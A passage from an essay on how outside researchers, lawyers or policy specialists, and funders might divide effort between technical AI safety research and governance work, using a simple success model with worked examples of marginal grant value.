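Outside researchers have less influence on training, so they should look first at work that helps both approaches, such as tests for regulators, ways to verify compute limits, and independent checks of companies' safety reports. In the starting example, a tool that raises g and a by one point each adds about 0.5 points of success. Such a tool is also less likely than a new alignment method to depend on a company's willingness to use it.

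An outsider with an unusual idea about a hard, poorly measured problem should still pursue it, particularly if few others would. Interpretability is another reasonable choice when open models are large enough to show the behaviour being studied.

If outside evaluators gained a legal right to see training data and partly trained models, this person should lean more towards technical safety, because one more skilled evaluator could then raise both a and b. If existing verification tools were shown to work on uncooperative developers, there would be less need for new tools. If her tests stay unused because no official will act on the results, she should rank advocacy higher.

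### A lawyer or policy specialist

A lawyer should normally choose governance, since she would need years of training to do useful technical research. Choosing a job within governance is harder. By Green-Lowe's estimate, a job that gets a bill passed is better than writing another academic paper. A government job may be better than either, because CAISI, state attorneys general and the European Commission need people who can turn broad duties into enforceable rules.

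The new Congress creates several urgent tasks for a specialist in the United States. She could write provisions for the defence bill, prepare questions for hearings, or draft emergency legislation that already settles definitions and appeal procedures. In a state with a new government, she might get a law passed while Congress and the president are still arguing. A single meeting with her alone may have little effect. CeSIA's head cites a canvassing study in which ten-minute conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and recommends repeated contact through several independent people.

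She should move from advocacy to drafting and enforcement if the president agrees to binding rules, because mistakes there would then matter most. State work would lose much of its value if Congress replaced strong state laws with weak federal duties. Strong evidence that research succeeds almost as often without rules as with them would make legislation to prevent loss of control less valuable, and she could then work on misuse or concentration of power instead.

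### A funder

A funder can hire for either field, so her own skills matter less. She should compare specific grants, because the average value of a field is a poor guide to the value of the next project in it. Suppose a grant to advocates would raise g by 0.5 points, and the same money would let researchers raise both a and b by 0.1 points. The advocates' grant is worth 0.5 × (a − b), so the two grants are equally valuable when a − b is 0.2. At the starting values, the advocates' grant adds 0.15 points and the research grant adds 0.1. If the advocates could raise g by only 0.2 points, the research grant would be better.

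A donor should also ask who else would pay for the work. Frontier companies already have commercial reasons to fund monitoring and training methods that make their products reliable. They have less reason to fund critics of their safety reports, advocates of rules they dislike or tools for detecting secret training runs. A donor's money is therefore likely to make more difference in those areas, if capable people are available to use it.

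Since nobody knows b very precisely, most large funders should support some of each. The case for moving more money to political work and to work that serves both approaches is stronger in late 2026 than it was a year earlier, because the election created new openings and agents are making routine experiments cheaper. Funders could also set money aside for the weeks after a serious incident, when an ordinary grant process would be too slow. They should not insist that every advocacy group do something new, because legislators often take an argument seriously only after several independent groups have made it.

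Several developments should change how she divides the money. If advocates have two years of friendly majorities and still fail to win any binding rule, she should lower her estimate of how far their work moves g. She would have a reason to stop funding those campaigns if the voters they reach grew more hostile to safety rules. Accurate predictions of how new models will behave would raise b and favour research that companies can adopt immediately. If a treaty began to look likely, she should move research money towards verification and slower projects that need the extra time.
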